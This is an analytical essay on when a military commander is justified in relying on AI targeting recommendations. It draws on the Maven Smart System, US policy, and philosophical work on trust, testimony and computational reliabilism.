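# When a commander may rely on an AI recommendation in a decision to kill

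## How an AI recommendation reaches a commander

A decision-support system is software that analyses data and offers a human an assessment, a ranked list or a course of action, without itself using force. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) points out that armed forces have had such software for decades. Air-defence crews use it to pick out objects in the sky, and planners use it to calculate how far an aircraft can fly on its fuel. These older programs follow rules that people wrote in advance, and the same input always yields the same output. Newer ones learn statistical patterns from large datasets, and some now include large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

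Newer targeting systems sort drone video, satellite images and intercepted calls and turn them into recommendations. A recommendation is any output that proposes a target, its priority, a weapon or an estimate of civilian harm. A human commander still gives the order to strike, but often cannot independently check whether the recommendation is right. A commander who acts on it anyway is relying on it. Commanders have always relied on sources they could not check, such as scouts, maps and informers, but software now covers much more of the path from raw observation to proposed target, and does so much faster.

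### Recommending a target and attacking one

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can identify, select and apply force to targets without human intervention. It need not contain any AI, and some people count landmines. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a farmer for a fighter attacks him unless something prevents it, whereas a decision-support system that makes the same mistake harms him only if a person believes the output and acts on it. How good a safeguard that person is depends on what they can see and have time to ask.

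The distinction between a system that advises and one that acts can be unclear. The American Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage what the system has found, and an automatic mode, in which it engages by itself. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that how a force configures and commands a system can matter more than the system's own properties.

Nadibaidze and colleagues sort decision-support systems by whether they describe, predict or prescribe. One product may do all three, and the three kinds of output can look equally reliable on a screen. "Four trucks are in the yard" is a description, "they will leave before dawn" is a prediction, and "hit them at two with this bomb" is a prescription.

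Diplomats have concentrated on autonomous weapons. Talks in Geneva in November 2026 failed to produce a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty on them, according to Banner and Backbone's newsletter *This Week in Palantalk* (2026). The definition debated there would not have covered software that leaves the attack to a human.

### One target, from the first image to the damage report

Doctrines divide targeting in different ways. Blanchard and Bruun condense several into a cycle of four phases: setting goals, identifying targets and the means to attack them, carrying out the mission, and assessing the result. In practice the phases overlap and loop back.

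Suppose that an enemy force fires rockets from somewhere near a town, and that a disused brickworks stands on the town's edge. The example is invented, but a large Western headquarters would typically split the jobs in it among its staff. Senior commanders have set the goal of stopping the rockets. Blanchard and Bruun think that the use of AI at this level is still more aspiration than practice, but the goal affects every later step because it determines where the drones look.

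The staff who manage the sensors send a drone over the brickworks for nine nights. A satellite photographs it when the sky is clear, and listening posts record mobile phones nearby. This produces more material than people can review. Nadibaidze and colleagues report that US drones in the Middle East had recorded over 4 million hours of video by 2019. The people who receive the recordings next cannot see what happened by day, under cloud or one street outside the frame.

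The frames first go through a vision model trained on images that people have labelled. The model marks a shape beside the kiln as a truck of the kind that carries rockets and attaches a score to it. An analyst then sees only the marked frames, so anything the model missed in the others goes unseen. The accuracy of such models is disputed. In US military testing as of 2024, Maven, the main American system, identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, against about 84 percent for human analysts, according to Tech Brew's *The automated war machine goes into hyperdrive*. But Frank Whitworth, as director of the US agency that analyses satellite imagery, claimed that its models meet or exceed human performance in detection. The two claims may concern different models and different images, so neither establishes the accuracy of the system as a whole.

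Next the software fuses the feeds by linking items from different sensors that seem to concern the same thing. A phone that an earlier intercept linked to a rocket unit was at the brickworks on three of the nine nights. The software combines the truck and the phone into one dot on a map, labelled "probable rocket store". The dot is easier to use than the separate items, but it hides how they were linked. The phone may have changed hands in the spring, or two of the listed sources may go back to one informer. Where the target is a person, fusion can mean matching someone's daily movements with those of suspected fighters, a method that press reports associate with Israel's Lavender system in Gaza.

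Analysts used to write the case for nominating a target. An AI system can now draft that case and rank it against others. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes a scenario in which analysts receive a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of collateral damage. Analysts start at the top, so the ranking determines which targets get their attention, and they never discuss candidates that scored too low.

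The next stage is the analyst check, in which a person reviews a proposed target before it reaches the commander. A careful analyst watches the clips, looks for an innocent explanation (a truck at a brickworks may be collecting bricks), compares the location with the list of protected sites and asks for another night of footage. A hurried analyst approves the target without these steps. In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson describes an army artillery targeter who began as a sceptic but found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept", with little view of why the machine had flagged each item. Either analyst may mark the target "validated", and the next person cannot tell from that word how long anyone looked. The check is important because intelligence personnel perform about 85 to 90 percent of targeting,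 according to an estimate that Nadibaidze and colleagues cite.

A specialist now pairs the target with a weapon and estimates the harm to civilians. Software can model the blast against a map of the buildings, estimate who is inside at two in the morning, and suggest a smaller bomb. Blanchard and Bruun note that some commentators expect AI to improve such estimates, for instance by mapping critical infrastructure. For the brickworks the estimate is three dead. The number travels on. The assumption behind it, that nobody sleeps in the drying sheds, stays in the specialist's file. (Families who lost their houses to shelling moved in last week.)

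The legal adviser (a judge advocate in US forces) reads the file and advises whether the brickworks is a military objective and whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military gain. Lawyers have no sensors of their own, so they test the reasoning on the facts in the file and will probably miss a wrong fact that agrees with the rest of it. Software has also begun to reach the staff who work alongside them. Blanchard and Bruun mention an American start-up that advertised a chatbot, purportedly trained on military doctrine and the law of war, to help choose munitions.

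The recommendation may reach the commander as a single page. A source who saw a demonstration of Maven told the BBC that officials frequently used language models when compiling one-page briefs for the chain of command (*Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, MyJoyOnline). Our invented commander has a picture, a label, a score, the number three, a weapon and the lawyer's opinion, and can approve, refuse, wait or ask questions. Asking is the most useful of these, but a commander who doesn't already suspect that the drying sheds matter won't ask about them.

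After approval, an aircrew or a missile battery carries out the strike. Until the strike, software may track the target and show which weapons are available. An aircrew with a camera over the target may notice washing on a line and break off, but a battery firing from 300 kilometres away may have only coordinates and a time.

After a strike, analysts compare images taken before and after it, with software that can help measure the damage to buildings. The images can show that the roofs are gone but not who was under them, and if nobody visits the site, it may stay on record as a rocket store.

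Military writers call this kind of arrangement human-machine teaming, in which people and machines share the steps of one task and each depends on the other's output. Perhaps a dozen people and several programs worked on the brickworks case, more than the one soldier and one machine that the phrase suggests. The people who read the page had not watched the video.

### Targets planned in advance and targets that turn up

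The brickworks is a planned target, known in doctrine as a deliberate target. It does not move, and the staff have days to build the file. The danger is that such a file can go out of date within a few months.

Dynamic targets appear during operations, too late for the planning cycle. For example, a launcher leaves a barn and will be gone in ten minutes. Somebody must still find the target, fix its position, track it, choose a weapon, engage and assess, but the people who do this may now be looking at the same screen at the same time. Rosen and Anderson-Samways's scene becomes a case of this kind when new intelligence indicates that the target is about to move. The analyst asks the system for options that use only the aircraft and weapons already on station. The available munition has a larger blast radius, so the system updates its estimate of collateral damage, and the commander and the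 lawyer have to weigh a possible escape against more danger to civilians. Unlike the staff in the brickworks case, they don't have an extra night of footage. A doubt that would have led to a second look must now either lead them to refuse the strike or have no effect on the decision.

### The Maven Smart System

The main working example of this is the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven. The US Department of Defense set up Project Maven in April 2017 to run computer vision over drone video, and by the end of that year it was supporting operations against the Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. Google worked on the project but did not renew its contract after its employees protested in 2018. Palantir, an American data-analysis company, is now the prime software integrator, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026). The system brings sensor and intelligence feeds into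 one interface, where users identify targets, weigh options and follow outcomes.

*The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) describes a video in which Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, explains Maven's appeal. Before Maven, he said, the work ran across eight or nine systems in which "humans were literally moving detections left and right". This was slow, but people handled each detection, and some of those people may have noticed odd ones.

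Use of Maven is spreading. In March 2026 the Pentagon reportedly moved to make it a "program of record", a status that makes it easier to adopt across the forces, according to Semafor's *Pentagon reportedly adopts Palantir as main AI system* (2026). NATO and Ukraine also use it, and Poland signed a five-year contract worth about $300 million on 27 November 2026, according to caleaeuropeana.ro's *Ar fi stupid să nu-l folosim* (2026).

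Manson told GZERO Media that more than 179 data feeds flow into Maven, and that it could process around 1,000 targets a day before language models were added and 5,000 a day with them. Processing a target does not mean striking it. At 5,000 a day, the system would process one target every 17 seconds around the clock, and if an analyst spent five minutes checking each one, the work would fill 52 eight-hour shifts a day. The reported figure doesn't show whether anyone checks every target or only those a commander means to attack.

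The comparison of 20 people with 2,000 goes back to *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology on how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps took up Maven. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* reports that the corps matched the output of the US targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000 staff and a reputation as the most efficient in US military history. The corps did this with 20 soldiers in exercises, according to the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance. Tech Brew later applied the ratio to the war with Iran, which is a stretch, because an exercise can show that a small team gets through the work but not how often it would have been wrong about a real town. According to the Georgetown report, the goal is to help a commander "process 1,000 tactical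 decisions an hour", or one every 3.6 seconds.

Tech Brew reports that Maven helped to choose and rank about 1,000 targets in Iran within 24 hours of the start of the American attack on 28 February 2026. Other accounts give this instead as the number of targets struck. Tech Brew does not say how many of the targets the software found and how many planners had loaded into it before the war. Even if 1,000 targets were struck in a day, people could have spent months working on each file, or much less time.

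Maven's language models changed during 2026. The Pentagon began building Claude, made by the American company Anthropic, into Maven in late 2024 to identify possible targets, track logistics and summarise intelligence, according to a Washington Post report relayed in Mail.ru's *WP*. The department later designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said in September that all the Maven work had moved off Claude "months ago" and that users now had ChatGPT and Grok, as Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. But the BBC's sources said that Claude was still in use in the week before 5 October, including in operations against Iran. On 5 October the department announced that it "has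 ceased the use of Anthropic products". About a week later, Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said that the replacement had already happened and had no operational impact, according to Stan (2026) in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*. The models now in Maven therefore appear to be OpenAI's and xAI's. This matters for reliance because what analysts had learnt about Claude's mistakes may not apply to the new models.

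### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The main US policy on autonomy in weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 (January 2023). It requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". It also requires rigorous testing, and senior officials must review some autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only targets an operator has selected, though its software may find potential targets and alert the operator to them.

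That last clause comes close to describing a decision-support system, but the directive is about weapons. Rosen and Anderson-Samways read it as not covering systems that analyse intelligence, generate target recommendations or rank courses of action, and they want the Pentagon to amend it to include them. On their reading, the directive covers software that cues targets inside a missile battery but not software that does much the same job at a headquarters for every battery in the theatre.

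Other law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions, Lyngaas writes, but sets no explicit limits on where AI may enter the "kill chain", the military's term for the steps from finding a target to hitting it. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told senators in spring 2026 that "humans make decisions". Some Democrats in Congress want to know whether AI contributed to the strike that hit a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026. Witnesses told Congress at a hearing in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

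Hegseth's statement could be true of every strike without settling when a commander is justified in relying on an AI recommendation. The commander at the brickworks did make the decision, but based it on a page whose contents nobody in the room could confirm first-hand. If the analysts who made the earlier checks were looking at the output of the same software, it is unclear what those checks add to the commander's own grounds. And if almost anyone in the commander's place would also have relied on the page, the duty to make that reliance reasonable may fall on those who put the system there.

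## Trust, reliance and justified reliance

The commander at the brickworks relied on a one-page brief. That leaves open whether the commander trusted the brief and whether relying on it was reasonable. Researchers often conflate these questions. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on how people use AI advice and finds that researchers still use "appropriate trust" and "appropriate reliance" interchangeably.

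### What the words mean

Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a person or system will perform. Trustworthiness is a property of the person or system, the ability and disposition to do what others expect. Reliance means acting on an output without independently establishing that it is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* adopts the philosopher Richard Holton's idea that relying on an event means planning on the supposition that it will happen, which people can do even while doubting it. Reliance is justified when the person has good grounds for it at the time, whether or not the output proves right.

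Each of these can occur without the others. An analyst may think a vehicle-recognition model almost infallible but still watch every clip because her orders require it. She trusts the model without relying on it. An officer who distrusts the same model may act on the position it gives for a launcher, because the launcher will be gone in ten minutes and no other sensor has picked it up. His reliance is justified if he has read trial results that are better than his opinion of the model. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier work in which people accepted advice despite reservations about the system that gave it. A unit that had trouble with an earlier model may also distrust its trustworthy replacement and leave it switched off.

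A person can also rely justifiably on something that is not trustworthy. Suppose an army tests a model thoroughly, and the enemy then builds plywood launchers that fool it. A commander who knows the test results but hasn't heard about the plywood launchers still has good grounds for relying on it, though the model is no longer trustworthy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls trust justified if it rests on good evidence, and well-grounded if the trusted party really is trustworthy. A commander who adopts an excellent system because its map looks professional has trust that is well-grounded but not justified.

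### Calibrated trust and appropriate reliance

A user's trust is calibrated when their confidence in a system matches how often it is right across many cases. Appropriate reliance, in a definition that Raees and Papangelis take from earlier work, is the ability to tell whether the advice in a particular case is correct and to act accordingly.

*Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports an experiment that shows how far trust and reliance can diverge. Participants gave a first answer to each of 30 problems, then saw an AI's answer and could switch to it. The analysis covered only problems where the two answers differed. Over-reliance was the share of the AI's wrong answers that people switched to, and under-reliance was the share of its right answers that they didn't switch to. One version of the AI was right 71 percent of the time. A participant who believed exactly that and always switched would have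 perfectly calibrated trust, but she would score 100 percent for over-reliance because she would also accept every wrong answer. Another participant might wrongly think the AI was right only half the time, yet rely on it almost perfectly because he had noticed which kinds of problem it got wrong and switched on all the others.

Experiments often measure trust and reliance in the same way. Benk and Sokol point out in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) that researchers have used the number of times a user follows the AI as a sign of either. An officer's approval rate of 95 percent is therefore hard to interpret. The officer may have judged each case and agreed, or may have stopped judging.

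These measures do not transfer easily to a strike. A participant who has already answered can compare that answer with the AI's, but a commander usually sees the question and the proposed answer together. Researchers also need to know which outputs were correct, and nobody may ever learn what was in the brickworks. Benk and Sokol add a further difficulty. In their example, an app correctly recommends the shorter of two paths to a hiker, but that path has no trees, a storm breaks, and he slips on the wet ground and injures his head. He also needed to consider whether to wait, turn back or ring somebody. Similarly, software may be right that there are rockets in the yard when the better decision is to watch for another night. A study that records only whether the commander accepted the recommendation will not show whether there was a better option.

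### Performance trust and moral trust

Someone who says they trust a system may mean several things. *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)* (Malle and Ullman, 2023) describes a questionnaire on how trustworthy people find a human, a robot or an animal. The original version divides trust into performance trust, which covers whether the other party is reliable and capable, and moral trust, which covers whether it is sincere and ethical. Each of these four qualities has four items, including "consistent" for reliable, "meticulous" for capable, "candid" for sincere and "has integrity" for ethical (HRI Scale Database, *Multidimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT)*, 2024). A newer version has five dimensions, and Malle and Ullman say the measure needs further validation. The questionnaire records how trustworthy people think something is, so a high score is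 not evidence that they are right.

The philosopher Nathan Wood applies the division to war in *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026). He imagines a system that dependably finds enemy vehicles and guides weapons into them but ignores whether civilians are nearby. It would deserve high performance trust but no moral trust. A rival system with safeguards might destroy fewer vehicles because it holds back when people are close. Wood thinks it is a mistake to ask which system is more trustworthy, because the question assumes a single scale. Trust also depends on the mission, since peacekeepers may distrust a lethal drone that a regular unit fighting another army trusts completely.

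If the first system only recommended targets, it might list three trucks with a confidence score. A commander could have excellent grounds for relying on it to identify the trucks but none for believing that the street is empty. A good record on trucks could lead the commander to treat the whole recommendation as dependable.

The fault is less clearly a moral one. The software lacks a capability because nobody built it in, and words like "sincere" and "ethical" apply more naturally to the people who fielded it with no other means of counting civilians. Wood admits that calling a machine ethical is somewhat awkward, and says that safeguards can show the sincerity of those who deploy it. Either way, the commander needs grounds for each thing the decision depends on.

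### Three commanders who approve the same strike

Three colonels, Hall, Pryce and Moss, each receive the recommendation to strike the brickworks. In this version the drying sheds are empty.

Hall knows how the system performed in trials on camouflaged launchers in similar country. She asks the analyst what else the truck could be, and learns that a patrol also saw rockets there and that its report never went into the software. She approves, and the rockets are there. Pryce has the same trial results, asks the same question, gets the same answers and approves. But in his case the rocket unit drove away under low cloud an hour earlier, and the strike kills two watchmen. Moss approves because he approves everything with a green label. In his case, as in Hall's, the rockets are there.

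Hall and Pryce relied justifiably and Moss did not. Hall and Pryce had the same information and used it in the same way, but their results differed because of an empty yard that Pryce had no means of seeing. A standard under which Hall's reliance was justified and Pryce's was not would have been useless to both of them when they had to decide, because they could have applied it only by knowing the result in advance. Moss was lucky, because he would also have approved Pryce's page, or a page with a school on it. Having the trial report that satisfied Hall unread in his inbox would not justify his reliance, because the report would have played no part in his decision.

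The difference shows up over many decisions. Suppose 80 of 100 recommendations are right. Moss approves all 100, so one in five of his strikes is wrong. If Hall's questions lead her to refuse 15 of the 20 wrong recommendations and 10 of the right ones, she approves 75, of which 5, or one in fifteen, are wrong. Any single strike of Moss's still has a four in five chance of looking like sound judgment afterwards. These figures are invented, and questions like Hall's may work much less well than they do here.

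Outcomes still matter as evidence about what to do next. Pryce has learnt that a launcher can leave under cloud cover without the file changing. If he approves the next such page without asking when anyone last saw the trucks, he no longer has the excuse of not knowing. Justified reliance also does not settle whether killing the watchmen was justified or only excusable.

*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) draws a related distinction for experiments. Outcome-graded reliance is appropriate if the person accepts the AI's advice when it is correct and rejects it otherwise. By that standard, Moss relied appropriately and Pryce did not. The paper rejects the standard because it depends on what happens afterwards. Strategy-graded reliance is appropriate if the person defers when the AI can be expected to do better than they would alone. By this standard, Pryce relied appropriately if the system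 is better than he is at spotting launchers, which is the right verdict. But so did Moss, who has no idea whether the system is any good. The strategy standard suits a headquarters deciding whether its officers should generally defer to a system. Whether one officer relied justifiably also depends on what that officer knew.

Moss would have better grounds for relying on green labels if the staff who tested the system had told him that the labels were dependable. Commanders learn most of what they know from what other people tell them.

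### Taking a person's word and taking a machine's

Hardwig (1985) argues in *Epistemic Dependence* that people can have good reasons to believe something without having the evidence for it, as long as they have good reasons to believe that someone else has good reasons to believe it. A patient believes a cardiologist in this way. Hardwig grants that such a belief may be false, and even that the expert may have had no good reasons for it.

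Hardwig's main example is a physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists collected the data, and five groups in different places went through more than 2 million pictures to find 47 events of the kind they wanted. Many of the 99 will not know how a given number in the paper was produced. The file on the brickworks is a smaller case of the same thing. Hardwig thinks insisting on checking everything oneself would be irrational, because it would lead to cruder beliefs. A commander who overruled the imagery analysts after a glance at the picture would probably do worse than they did.

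But Hardwig says a sound chain of this kind has to end with someone who has the evidence. If an analyst watched the clip of the truck, the chain ends with her. If she only accepted the mark the model put on it, nobody in the chain has seen that the shape is a truck. They have at most evidence that the model is usually right about trucks. Relying on the model is then more like reading a thermometer than hearing a witness. People can be justified in relying on a thermometer, but their grounds are its record in similar conditions.

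Hardwig claims that a layman's reasons for believing an expert are not evidence for what the expert says. Almassi (2007), in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, rejects that claim but accepts that laymen depend on experts. The disagreement matters little for a commander because, as Hardwig himself remarks, the layman's reasons depend on the expert's reasons however one uses the word "evidence".

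However, an analyst can answer questions that nobody foresaw. If the commander asks whether anyone has looked in the drying sheds, the analyst can say no, and that answer may stop the strike. A program that marks trucks cannot do this. A language model connected to it can produce a fluent reply, but the commander needs grounds for relying on that reply as well. Wood makes the same point about software that explains its own results. Questioning people also has limits. Hardwig admits that a layman's questions will expose only the more obvious quacks, because it usually takes an expert to judge the answers.

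Analysts can also go beyond the question. Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) describes trusting as letting someone look after something one cares about, usually with some discretion over how to do it. An analyst asked only about trucks may use that discretion to mention the washing line behind them, but Wood's vehicle finder leaves it out.

For Baier, trusting people means depending on their good will, while merely relying on them can mean depending only on their habits. Kant's neighbours are said to have relied on his habits in this way, setting their clocks by his walks. If he had slept in one day, they would have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. (Many philosophers have since treated every breach of trust as a betrayal, though *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* notes that Baier wrote "betrayed, or at least let down".) An analyst who marks a target "validated"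 without watching the clip lets the commander down, whereas a model that mislabels the truck can only disappoint. People who tested the model carelessly may also have let the commander down. Reliance on the model can still be justified. Baier writes that "we can still rely where we no longer trust", and Kant's neighbours had good reason to rely on his walks because they had observed them for years.

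Speakers can deceive as well as make mistakes, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* asks what reason anyone has to take their word. Hardwig lists suspicions that can justify refusing to believe an expert: a stake in the outcome, an unwillingness to admit a mistake, loyalty to colleagues, and pressure from the profession. A vision model has none of these motives, but the company that sold it has a stake in the outcome, and the officers who set its threshold may have been under pressure to find more targets. A commander can question an analyst in person, but will probably never meet the people who chose the threshold.

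An analyst with a reputation to lose has a reason to be careful, and a commander who knows her past work has grounds for believing her. The threat of blame can have the same effect, but it can also bias analysts. If their superiors punish them for every missed launcher and never for a false one, they will nominate more doubtful trucks as targets. A model has no reputation to lose and nobody can blame it, but it can have a much fuller record than a person. Testers can run it on 10,000 labelled images overnight, whereas few headquarters know how often a particular captain is right. A commander can therefore be justified in relying on a model, provided that tests supply the assurance that used to come from the analyst having something to lose. Who is responsible for the deaths is a separate question, and the fact that nobody can blame software matters a great deal to it.

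*Human-Machine Teaming’s Shared Cognition Changes How War is Made* (2025), a commentary by Peter Layton for the British defence think tank RUSI, repeats reports that Israeli personnel treated the outputs of Lavender as equivalent to a human's. Layton also writes that the Israeli military had apparently assessed the system as more accurate than people at identifying suspected Hamas members. If that assessment was sound and the personnel knew of it, they had the same kind of grounds for relying on Lavender as people have for relying on a thermometer. Simply coming to regard Lavender as a colleague would not have given them such grounds.

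### Users as handlers

In July 2026 Wood proposed that people who work with systems whose workings are opaque and whose behaviour is partly unpredictable should see themselves as handlers, like soldiers who work with combat assault dogs. He thinks neither the tool nor the human colleague is the right model for such systems. Armies already trust animals whose workings are opaque and that sometimes disobey. According to Wood, familiarity makes this possible. A handler senses when the dog is likely to misbehave, much as a tank commander can feel that something is wrong with the vehicle before finding the fault. Owners may trust their pets more than an animal psychologist would, though the psychologist knows more about why animals behave as they do.

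Under the proposal, future handlers would take part in training a system, learn what data went into it and try to trick it into failing. They would then know its weak points first-hand, and know that nobody can be sure how it will behave somewhere new. In the field they would have to halt any strike that seemed too dangerous to civilians, and they would answer for the system's mistakes, as a dog's handler answers for a bite. Afterwards they would help repair it and have a say in any retraining. Wood contrasts this with an army that buys a finished product and hands it to "users", which he compares to buying a trained dog and expecting it to obey a stranger.

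Wood identifies several limits to the comparison between dogs and AI systems. One dog's mistake doesn't spread to other dogs, whereas a fault in networked software can appear on many platforms at once. Dogs err out of fear or frenzy, while software errs because of bad or poisoned data, programming errors or electronic warfare, so the warning signs differ. Handlers may also grow too fond of their machines. Wood cites a news report of a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover a robot, taking the kind of risk the robot was meant to spare soldiers. Finally, dogs and people can show each other sincerity, but it is unclear how an AI system could be sincere.

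The comparison with dogs may also encourage unwarranted trust. Most people like dogs and think of trained ones as loyal, and Wood wants handlers to view their systems as teammates whether or not the systems are really agents. He acknowledges the worry that the comparison could encourage such trust and reduce scrutiny, but leaves it to psychological research. The danger seems greater than that suggests. Familiarity reliably makes people feel that they know what an animal will do, but Wood concedes in a footnote that it may not improve their predictions unless they also have some technical knowledge. If so, familiarity could make handlers more confident than they have reason to be.

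People also need to see a system succeed and fail to develop a feel for it. A dog handler sees at once that the dog has bitten the wrong man, but an analyst at a headquarters may never find out that a supposed rocket store was a brickworks. After a year of accepting the system's recommendations, the analyst may know its outputs well but know little about its mistakes. Trying to trick the system during training is therefore the most useful part of Wood's proposal, because the handler then learns the right answer. That knowledge can still go out of date, as it may have done when Maven's language models changed.

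The handler would usually be the analyst who works with the system every day, rather than the commander. A commander who approves a strike because the analyst seems untroubled is again taking a person's word, and needs some reason to think the analyst would have noticed a problem.

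## The conditions that justify reliance

A commander who relies on a targeting model needs reasons to think it is dependable, but can't get them by tracing how it reached its output, because a modern vision model performs millions of small calculations, more than even its engineers could follow. Philosophers of science had already encountered this problem with computer simulations, and one of their answers applies fairly well to targeting.

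### Believing a result that nobody can follow

*Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) calls a process opaque to a person who cannot access and check every step of its justification. Most scientific computing is opaque to everyone in this sense, because no human has the time or memory to go through the steps. If people had to check every step to be justified in believing a result, nobody would be justified in believing a climate simulation.

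Their answer starts from reliabilism, the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman illustrates this with an espresso machine. If a reliable machine makes a good cup today, tomorrow's will probably be good too, but a good cup from an unreliable machine is luck.

Under standard reliabilism, a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer doesn't know that the process is reliable. On this view, Colonel Moss, who approves everything with a green label, is justified if the labels happen to be dependable. Durán and Formanek's stricter version, computational reliabilism, requires anyone who claims that a method is reliable to give reasons, though nobody has to check the calculation itself.

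They list four sources of such reasons:

1. Verification and validation. Verification establishes that the program correctly implements the model its designers wrote down, and validation compares its results with the world.
2. Robustness analysis, which looks at whether models built in different ways agree.
3. A history of successful and unsuccessful use.
4. Expert knowledge, which they consider weak by itself because experts can be idiosyncratic.

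One example of robustness is a pair of simulations of an epidemic in Italy. One represented individual people and the other populations linked by travel. They produced closely matching dates for the epidemic's peak, but in the second the epidemic reached 5 to 10 percent more of the population. Researchers therefore had better grounds for believing the predicted peak date than the predicted size of the epidemic.

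Validation is probably the strongest reason to rely on a model that finds rocket launchers, since testers can park launchers and lorries under nets and count the model's mistakes. Robustness, or agreement between models, is easy to overrate because two models trained on the same labelled images may make the same error. A history of use is also worth less than it seems if nobody visited the sites after the strikes, because it then mostly shows which recommendations commanders approved.

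Durán has since extended the theory from simulations to algorithms in general, and *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021) applies it to medical AI. Koskinen, in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, doubts that accounts of this kind settle how trust works when scientists depend on opaque AI. Durán and Formanek admit that whatever shows a method is reliable must be reliable too, and that they cannot say where that chain ends.

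Schmidt and Blatt (2026) make a criticism in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* that matters more to a headquarters. They argue that because a person holds the belief, the program and its user together have to be reliable. In their example, a rescue robot's screen labels an object "door, 100%". A novice concludes that it is certainly a door, while someone who knows the system's limits is more cautious. The novice's way of forming beliefs may be unreliable and the expert's reliable, though both see the same label.

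### Seven conditions, failing one at a time

Computational reliabilism is about methods, but a commander has to decide about a single output. Here is an invented case in which the commander has good reason to rely on the output. Rockets have been hitting a town. A model that finds launchers in drone video flags one in a dry riverbed, with a confidence of 95 percent. Testers have tried the model on this type of launcher, in similar terrain and with similar crews, and 95 percent of the outputs with that score were right. The video is four minutes old, and the commander can watch it. Nobody has reported anything that points to another explanation. No patrol or second drone can get there before the launcher moves. If the model is wrong, the object is almost certainly one of the many abandoned lorries in the riverbed, and the strike will hurt nobody.

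Relying on the output looks justified here. It stops being justified if any one of seven things changes.

The first condition is that the test matches the task. Suppose a model scored 95 percent in trials of telling launchers from lorries, and burnt-out launchers counted as launchers. The score is accurate, but it doesn't show how well the model can tell whether a launcher still works, which is what the commander needs to know. Wood gives a real example in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*. Anti-radiation missiles very predictably lock on to the strongest radio source, but they generally cannot tell a military source from a civilian one. A crew that fires them where both are present is therefore using a reliable weapon for a task it cannot do.

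The present circumstances also have to resemble those of the test. If snow has fallen on the riverbed and no trial took place in snow, the model may still be right nineteen times in twenty, but nobody has grounds for saying so. In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) recall that models that had predicted shopping and traffic well began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. They also warn that a model trained to find flooded buildings in Houston may do badly in Germany. The circumstances include the users. As Wood points out, a rifle jams more often in a sandy desert than in a temperate forest, but less often for a marine who keeps clearing the sand out of it. A trial with the manufacturer's best operators may therefore show little about how the system will perform for a tired reservist on the night shift.

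The stated confidence should be calibrated. Suppose that in the trials only 70 percent of the outputs scored at 95 percent were right. The model could still be useful if outputs with high scores were right more often than those with low scores, but a commander who reads "95 percent" will think the chance of a mistake is 5 percent when it is really 30 percent. A commander who knew the trial results could correct for this. Probasco and colleagues suggest that instead of announcing a 90 percent chance of an uprising, a system could report that unrest followed in 90 percent of past cases with the same indicators. A reader can then ask how many cases there were.

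The data must also be current and traceable. Suppose a drone photographed a launcher in a riverbed yesterday evening, and the launcher has since moved. The time on the commander's screen is when the software produced the recommendation, not when the drone took the picture. The model identified the launcher correctly, but the commander would be bombing an empty riverbed. Only someone who can trace the recommendation back to the picture will discover that the picture is old. Tracing also reveals when many reports come from one source. Probasco and colleagues note that one platform can flood the data stream with reports from a single sensor, and that people and computers then both give that sensor too much weight.

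The commander must also know nothing that counts against this particular output. Suppose the commander's own engineers radioed an hour ago that they were towing a captured launcher up the riverbed. The model's record is still as good, but it is no longer a reason to strike. Villar, in *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, argues that finished target profiles make such knowledge harder to apply, because the system selects the features it treats as relevant and the operator loses the context that gave them meaning. She accepts tools that only display information and leave the assessment to people. Her contrast between the two seems too sharp, since a profile that comes with its clips and sources gives much of the context back to an operator who has time to open them. Without those clips and sources, an officer who knew about the engineers might not connect their message with a dot labelled "launcher".

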